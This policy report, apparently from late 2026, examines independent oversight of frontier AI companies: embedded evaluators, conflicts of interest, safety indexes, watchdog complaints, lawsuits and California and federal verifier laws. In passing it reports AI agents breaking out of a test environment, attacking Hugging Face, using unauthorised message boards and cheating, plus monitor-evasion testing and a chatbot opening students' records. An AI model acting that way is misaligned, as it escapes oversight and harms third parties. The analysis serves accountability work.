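In September, the consulting company Accenture became the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. Anthropic's annual share is almost three times the $71 million that donors promised METR in six months of 2026. Some of the investment may not pay for independent checks, but a large consultancy working for a client can clearly get money and staff that a nonprofit can't.

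The joint business group is hard to reconcile with the letter's rule against other commercial business. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and a damaging report on Anthropic's models could hurt a product it is helping to sell. Accenture is also investing its own money in the evaluation work, so it has a reason to maintain the relationship.

It is less clear whether the payment itself is a problem. The letter rules out rewards that depend on the findings, but it doesn't forbid a company to pay for an evaluation, so a fixed fee would be allowed. Even with a fixed fee, the evaluator's next contract might depend on what it reports. Accenture is so large that it would survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run the Anthropic work might worry more about losing it. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can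 trust what they report".

Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. If several developers paid into a common fund and somebody else chose the evaluators, no single company could punish an unwelcome report by hiring a different firm. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but said a handful of entities should not control oversight.

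METR is more financially independent, but it has an intellectual stake in the companies' safety policies. It prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Because METR helped invent it, METR may be slower than others to conclude that the whole approach is inadequate, even if it criticises how a company applies it.

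Most criticism of METR is about its personal connections. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Others point to METR's origins in the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and later went to work at Anthropic. The grant predates METR as a separate organisation, and METR's website does not name Coefficient Giving among its funders. But many people in the small field of AI safety have worked together, taken money from the same donors or have friends in common.

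METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Its conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any that remain in the reports they affect. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic is buying favourable findings, but it does less to address the worry that METR's and Anthropic's staff share assumptions so basic that neither group notices them, since people can't disclose assumptions they haven't noticed.

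METR's record doesn't settle the question either. It said publicly that Anthropic's case for ruling out misalignment was far from adequate, which an organisation protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to do. Yet it also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a friendly evaluator would have. To tell honest agreement from bias, someone with no ties to either organisation would have to examine the same evidence, and outsiders can't do that where it is redacted. Evaluators from a different background, such as academics with no connection to the AI safety field or security firm staff who think like hackers, would at least make different mistakes.

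### Embedded staff and their hosts

An evaluator who starts with no ties to a company will still form some by working there. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "get their badge, and their desk" and go to staff drinks on Friday nights. They come to see employees as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, so his advice is in tension. Evaluators have to talk to engineers to understand the records, but if they talk every day, they may start to see every problem as the engineers do. Longer stays increase both the understanding and the risk. David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitors, which left little time for friendships, and a short visit with a clear task may suit that kind of work better than a permanent desk. Evaluators need to stay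 longer to follow how a company makes decisions over many months.

Anthropic bases its comparison with bank supervision on the fact that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers before they harm the public. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that resident bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can't legally choose them or send them home. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and it could legally end the arrangement when the agreement allowed it.

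Rotating staff, as bank supervisors do, could also reduce divided loyalties, but six people are too few to rotate easily, particularly if each needs months to learn how the company works. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. These would stop employees from judging recent colleagues and evaluators from going easy on a possible future employer. But METR recruits from frontier developers, so strict cooling-off rules would worsen its shortage of researchers.

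Separating the people who collect the evidence from those who judge it would take fewer resources. Embedded staff could gather documents and interviews, while colleagues who had never met anyone at the company decided what the evidence meant. Anthropic's rule isolating the six from the rest of METR prevents this for now. It also keeps the work from the METR colleagues who know the team well and are best placed to notice if it has become too sympathetic to the company.

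### Whether evaluations mainly help the companies

Some campaigners think that evaluations do harm even when the evaluators are honest. They argue that a test for dangerous abilities protects people only if someone will stop a model that fails it, and that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to hold back a model. Companies can still point to their evaluators as a sign of responsibility. The campaigners also object that evaluators accept a system in which a company may carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. They think a company whose product might cause a catastrophe should have to show that the product is safe, and that the money and talent now going into evaluations should go into campaigning for such a rule.

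Defenders of evaluation answer that the rule and the tests depend on each other. Legislators can more easily require a check that somebody already knows how to do, and a law telling companies to prove their models safe would be meaningless if nobody could judge the proof. Evaluators also supply facts that campaigners use. METR and Redwood Research told the public how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together, and their account has become part of the case for slowing AI development. These arguments are persuasive for evaluations that are made public, but they don't show that money and people are now divided correctly between evaluating and campaigning.

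The campaigners' best point is about the burden of proof. METR's reassurances have depended on the limits of current models, and once models outgrow those limits, METR may have to say that it doesn't know whether a model is safe. That answer would be enough to stop a company if a rule required it to prove safety, but under the White House accord, which President Trump has called "morally binding", the company could go ahead anyway.

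The credibility a company gains from an evaluation depends partly on what the evaluator is free to say publicly. In 2024, METR said that nobody should treat its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, trying to take back credibility it had never meant to give. Its recent reports describe the limits of its access near the start, so readers can easily notice if a company quotes only the favourable sentence. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier has less protection, because Anthropic can announce the partnership straight away and decide later whether to approve the report.

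## Monitoring without the companies' permission

Nonprofits that work only from public evidence don't need a company's approval to start or to publish. They lack the internal records behind METR's best findings, but they can rank companies, accuse them of breaking the law and take them to court. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back would hesitate to do any of that.

### Grading companies on what they disclose

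The broadest comparison of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety" (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities).

The institute's staff collected model documentation, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

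| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
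| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey ranked in the top five. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but not answering also lowers a company's score, because one of the 37 indicators is whether it answered. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's F therefore means that the graders saw little evidence of safety work, though DeepSeek may be doing some in private.

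The letter grades are also less exact than they look. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Because the overall score averages six areas, scoring 0.12 higher in any one of them would have raised its overall grade to a C+. If five experts graded that area, two of them could have done this by giving OpenAI a C+ instead of a C. The broad order is more reliable, since Google DeepMind is 0.69 ahead of Meta.

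The graders' comments are more useful than the grades. The graders compared successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. In the survey, OpenAI also disclosed for the first time that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use.

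Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several graders share its concerns. These views show in some of the indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models well. Mistral objected that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for indicators such as protecting safeguards from later training, which nobody can guarantee once a model is public. But Mistral also had no published safety framework, and a company can write one even if it releases its models' weights.

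A more serious weakness is that the institute has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also cannot assess how well they protect their models from theft, for example, because they rarely disclose it. The graders put OpenAI first for risk assessment on evidence collected up to 3 June, and within weeks its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The graders had seen part of the problem and urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it began instead of afterwards. But they could not have learned from any public document that the test environment was not secure.

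Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He cited the fact that more than half of them took part as evidence that they care, though xAI, for the first time, did not answer.

### Testing models after their release

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it themselves rather than rely only on company documents. METR marks three of its evaluation reports "No company involvement". They cover DeepSeek-V3 (February 2025), DeepSeek-R1 (March 2025) and a group of models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen series (June 2025).

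Testers can download an open-weight model, connect it to their own task software and run it as often as they can afford. They can read everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and can train it further, which METR couldn't do with GPT-4 in 2023 even though OpenAI was cooperating. In these respects, testers can get deeper access to an open-weight Chinese model without its developer's help than to a closed American model with its developer's cooperation. They can also keep their copy so that someone can repeat the test years later. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't run new tests on the model behind most of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down.

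The main drawback is delay. METR published its report on DeepSeek-R1 about six weeks after the model came out. Anthropic shared Claude Opus 5.5 with METR in advance, and METR's report on it is dated the day the model was released. If METR had found R1 dangerous, people would already have had copies for weeks, and nobody could have recalled them. The report could still have warned those who needed to defend themselves.

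Outsiders can run the same kind of test on closed models through the public product. The researcher peralice's small study of cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 took only a couple of days. But testers see less, because the developer normally hides the model's full reasoning, and the developer can close their accounts.

METR lists no tests without company involvement after June 2025, although open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier since then. METR has few researchers, and those testing downloaded models are unavailable for work inside developers, where METR can learn things that nobody else can. Prioritizing that work makes sense for METR, but it leaves the testing of open-weight models, which needs no one's consent, to less experienced groups.

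### Keeping a record of incidents

Public databases collect failures that have already become public. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a link to a published account of a failure. Editors decide whether the account meets the database's threshold and whether it describes a new case or adds to one they have already recorded.

The editors' checks keep out duplicates, rumours and cases that have nothing to do with AI, but they can't establish what happened inside a company. If a company gives a misleading account of an incident and the press repeats it, that account will probably end up in the database. A small team can manage the work, since the editors recorded only about one incident a day in 2025.

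The cases that never reach the press are a much bigger gap. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had been investigating OpenAI, sued the company in November. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two figures may count different things, and nobody has independently confirmed the figure of 80. If they are comparable, the public could read about fewer than a quarter of the cases OpenAI knew of.

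A database that relies on published reports can't include failures that nobody has reported publicly or recognised, however many editors it has. If an AI agent breaks into a business's website, the business may see only an ordinary intrusion and have no reason to report it to anyone who tracks AI.

### Holding a company to its own promises

Watchdogs can also compare what a company has promised with what it does. The Midas Project, which specialises in this, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). The group's complaints gained legal weight in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

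The Midas Project filed its first complaint under California's new AI safety law in February, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The complaint alleged that the company released it without the safeguards its own framework called for at that level, which guard against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that the company should have clarified its rules before the release.

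The next dispute was simpler than that one, which was about how to read a sentence. In May, OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, as *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control.

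OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that the new framework explained how its existing practices met regulatory requirements. This response doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. Anyone can repeat the Midas Project's check in an afternoon, so this complaint is considerably stronger than the February one.

Neither complaint has a known outcome. In February Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The November lawsuit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and centres on the Hugging Face attack. The Midas Project may have helped draw the state's attention to OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that it did.

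This method works best against companies that make precise promises. Johnston told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", so a company that wants to avoid such complaints can promise less or word its promises more vaguely. The Index's graders already criticize safety frameworks for rarely putting numbers on their danger thresholds, which makes it hard for the public to tell when a company has crossed one.

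### Petitions and lawsuits

Nonprofits can ask officials to enforce laws that they can't enforce themselves. Because OpenAI started as a charity, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a say over what happens to its assets. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. More than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to investigate and stop the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). OpenAI replied that its board intended to strengthen the nonprofit.

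The coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, got part of what it wanted. OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control and completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, under an agreement with Bonta's office. In a press release, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition calls itself one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation and the company's change of plan. That is plausible, but Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its for-profit turn in the same period, so it is hard to know whose pressure changed the plan. The nonprofit's control may also mean little in practice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company.

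In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the nonprofit's board was independent enough. Much of its evidence came from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, including text messages between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Microsoft executives. Metz and Rocha report in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that the jury rejected Musk's case because he filed it too late, without considering his claims. But by then the trial had made public internal messages that no nonprofit could have forced the companies to release.

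On 12 November, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their evidence is almost entirely public and consists of documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly.

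The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so they argue that the companies forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They also have to persuade a judge that past incidents and fears about the future justify halting five companies' main business, which is a lot to ask under a consumer protection law. Bonta sued under the same law four days later but asked for less. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

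The nonprofits' suit could be useful even if they never get their freeze. If the judge lets it go ahead, they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which is closer to what outside monitors want. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards, though it is unclear whether the motion influenced that decision.

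Some groups put pressure on companies as customers or neighbours. Jasmine Charbonier, a marketing consultant, told Nonprofit Quarterly that her team had tested a tool for screening tenants, found that it disproportionately marked Black and Hispanic clients as high risk, and turned it down. Such a refusal matters to a small supplier but very little to a company with millions of business customers. Data centres are easier to challenge because they need land, water and power from a particular place. According to AI Now Institute, local campaigns led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. They can slow the industry's growth, but they don't show how its models behave.

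### Rules against testing

People who test closed models without an agreement may break the rules for using them. To find out whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email, a researcher has to ask for one, which the company's terms forbid anyone to do. ReadWrite reported that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter in 2024 saying that companies applied such rules so broadly that outside testers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action.

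They asked for a "safe harbor", a commitment by companies to leave responsible testers alone, and for direct channels to report the testers' findings. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said embarrassing a company in public was the only way to have an impact.

Companies have since partly met the second request. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting certain faults, and Meta's covered some catastrophic risks, according to Future of Life Institute. But each company decides what its bounty covers, and a researcher who studies something outside that scope, such as whether a chatbot encourages delusions, may get no protection from it. Evaluators were still asking for protection from retaliation in their open letter of September 2026, which suggests that the main request of 2024 remains largely unmet.

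The threat probably affects some testers more than others. If a company closed a well-known evaluator's account, the closure would attract attention and the company would have to explain it. A graduate student whose thesis depends on an account has more reason to choose a safer subject, and nobody would know that a test had been avoided. Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because testers can run their own copies without a company account.

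### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also use lawsuits to demand documents from watchdogs. In 2025, while fighting Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups considered the demands far too broad and saw them as intimidation.

Johnston learned of his subpoena on the evening of 19 August, when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal documents. He later said OpenAI had asked for every message and document his group had about the restructuring. He said it had also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to, and what the group had told the former employees. In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore also reported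 Johnston's claim that insurance brokers then refused to insure the Midas Project because of the news coverage.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a youth-led group that supported SB 53, while the bill was still before the legislature. It asked for any documents about Musk's role in founding the group and any communications with him or with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said there were none, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

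Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to silence anyone. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for the Musk case and to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that having a sheriff deliver them was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

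His explanation is most convincing for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, since a defendant may reasonably ask whether the other side is paying its allies. It is less convincing for the Midas Project, which denied ever taking Musk's money and had criticised his AI company, xAI, more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI. A list of the congressional offices the group had spoken to would have revealed little about who funded it.

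Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand is a heavy burden for an organisation with one employee, who has to search every message and find a lawyer before he can go back to work. The request about former employees could do more lasting damage. Watchdogs without access rely on former employees to tell them where to look, and those people may stop talking if they think the company could learn their names. The Midas Project kept going and filed both of its SB 53 complaints after the subpoena, but it is impossible to know which sources, if any, it lost.

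### Models that outsiders never see

Nearly all of these methods depend on what a company has released, published or had to disclose in court. Public evidence is therefore weakest for unreleased models, which companies now use internally for months. The public cannot download or use these models, and a company may not publish safety documents about them until it is ready to sell the models.

Outsiders sometimes get clues when an employee speaks up, or when a company reports a delay in a securities filing or builds a data centre too large to hide. Such clues can show that a company is training a large model, but not whether the model cheats, tampers with its own monitoring or attacks other people's computers. The public first heard of the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI announced it on 21 July, though OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

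Even California, which served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, has not learned the full extent of the attacks. Bonta's office said this was because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The company could ignore the same questions from a nonprofit.

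## What laws and public institutions add

California could subpoena OpenAI and then sue it. Governments can also fine a company that breaks the rules, and they can pay for monitoring every year out of taxes or fees. A nonprofit has none of these powers, though a judge may let it demand documents during its own lawsuit. The table shows what action governments had taken on frontier developers by early December 2026.

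| Law, bill or agreement | What companies must do | Who checks | After a bad finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; the duties fall on auditors | Auditors that a company chooses to hire | The state can strike off a bad auditor | Signed in September 2026; rules still to come |
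| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety information; report incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; due to start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models | The European Commission, and outside evaluators with exceptions | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; limits on the model | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
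| FRONTIER Act (US) | Publish a framework; undergo audits; the largest also hire a licensed verifier | Auditors, verifiers and the Commerce Department | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Bill, not passed |
| White House accord | Develop AI safely; work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Whoever the company picks | Nothing | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its safety framework, so the tiny Midas Project was the one to notice the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's safety documents. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits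 from 2030. Its backers dropped the audits to satisfy opponents, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A court order to change a practice would matter far more than a fine.

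### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law sets a high bar for what counts, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage, and the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. That is why Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials in September how the state could extend this reporting requirement to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

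Even a broader duty could miss the cases that give the earliest warning. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault when they saw the access logs, but nobody recorded it as an incident because no rule required it. The EU's reporting duties for high-risk systems wouldn't have helped, because they don't apply until December 2027 and cover serious incidents, not near misses.

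August, an AI auditor, proposes that governments require registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports by a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits of test environments as well as released products. None of these requires a company to slow down. The audits would have mattered most in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. But August's own example is a small public chatbot, and registering frontier models would not affect chatbots of that kind.

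### California decides who may audit

The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September regulate the people who check AI companies. SB 813 creates a class of Independent Verification Organizations, which are generally private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The nonprofit Fathom proposed the idea in June 2025, and California is the first state to write it into a detailed law.

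The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state's Government Operations Agency choose IVOs. An applicant must show that it has qualified staff, describe its tests and methods, and manage its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, misleading statements or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

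Every year an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at the companies. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. An earlier draft included a state commission and minimum safety standards, but legislators removed both on 24 August. This satisfied BSA, a trade group for software companies, which had argued that companies' own impact assessments and risk management could serve the same purpose without the problems of outside audits.

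Companies have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the company had an audit that met the standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case. That could reward a company for buying a thorough audit or merely any audit that meets the standards, depending on how closely judges read the reports.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who carries out an audit of an AI system required by California law must be registered with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work. They must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe its limitations and the steps needed to fix any faults. Nobody who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous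 12 months may work on it. People could still move between developers and evaluators. METR, for example, could recruit from Anthropic as long as the recruits didn't audit anything they had recently been responsible for.

No state law requires a test like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the law probably would not cover it. The register may therefore contain little about the evaluations that have revealed the most about frontier models.

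Newsom's executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for the IVO rules from January 2028 to May 2027 and set up the expert panel whose recommendations came out on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants compulsory independent testing, licences that the state can revoke, and incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The panel would also let the state shut down a dangerous model when the company refuses to act. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the checks would cover training and development as well as deployment, and that the state could cap the use of AI to build better AI. Legislators can start turning these recommendations into bills on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on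 incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### How a federal verifier would work

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could still pass this audit. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and a competent IVO should not approve a weak framework.

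According to the text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the arrangement would run as follows:

1. A would-be verifier gives the Commerce Department a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods will keep up with new models.
2. A new Under Secretary for AI Security grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that the plan is adequate.
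3. The company hires a licensed IVO and must give it the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
4. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same moment.
5. The company has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more to say whether that is enough.
6. The company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

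If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

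Several of these rules address problems that METR has had. The company couldn't limit the IVO to an API connection or an agreed list of questions, and the IVO would have to say in its report where the company had held something back. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the whole report, so the public would no longer have to rely only on the evaluator's word about what was redacted. Federal and state law officers could also challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Other people, including the nonprofits that would read the public version, would have no such right, and the unredacted reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

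The standard is vague. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company would pass if its safeguards keep risk low enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. METR's reviews show how hard it is just to estimate the risk. An IVO would also have to weigh that estimate against benefits the company has an incentive to overstate, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

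The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the Under Secretary to review this threshold in light of advances in algorithms, but allows only increases. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less computation.

### Would paid verifiers rubber-stamp?

Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft, addresses this risk by licensing evaluators. An evaluator that could lose its licence over a poor-quality report has a stronger reason to be accurate than to please a client.

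Yet under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the company would still choose its verifier, and neither bill stops it from paying that verifier. The verifier's fear of losing its licence therefore has to outweigh the client's influence. The federal bill tries to ensure this with an unusual rule. If models that an IVO has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, the government must revoke its licence, unless the IVO had already reported the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the company fail to carry it out. This gives an IVO a reason to report any problem it suspects, but it may also lead the IVO to list every fault it can imagine, making the serious ones harder to notice.

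The threat works only if someone finds out that the IVO was wrong, and for catastrophic risks, someone needs to find out before the harm occurs. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If the government used that power regularly, an IVO couldn't count on its mistakes staying hidden, but each repeat assessment would take up scarce specialists' time.

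The courts would do little to help, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity may be necessary, since few organisations would sign a report that could bankrupt them. But it is in tension with Fathom (2026), which praised the bill for creating verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

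Fathom also expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods. That may happen when developers want to learn about their own weaknesses. But a developer that only needs a licensed verifier's approval has a motive to look for a lenient one, as Scholl warned.

California's panel suggests letting state officials assign verifiers to developers, which would remove the verifiers' reason to please the companies they check. Officials could also spread the few competent teams across the developers. But the officials would need to know which teams are competent, and developers would have good reason to ask whether a verifier they didn't choose can protect their secrets.

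Besides money, the need for access also makes evaluators cautious. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported. METR takes no payment from the companies, so in its case the pressure comes from needing access, which the FRONTIER Act would guarantee to IVOs. A small nonprofit could also work as a subcontractor to a licensed IVO. For example, METR could test a company's monitors while a large firm handled the records and paperwork, although METR's free use of companies' models might first have to satisfy the government's independence rules.

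### A bill that is still changing

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package. In late November the sponsors were still rewriting the bill.

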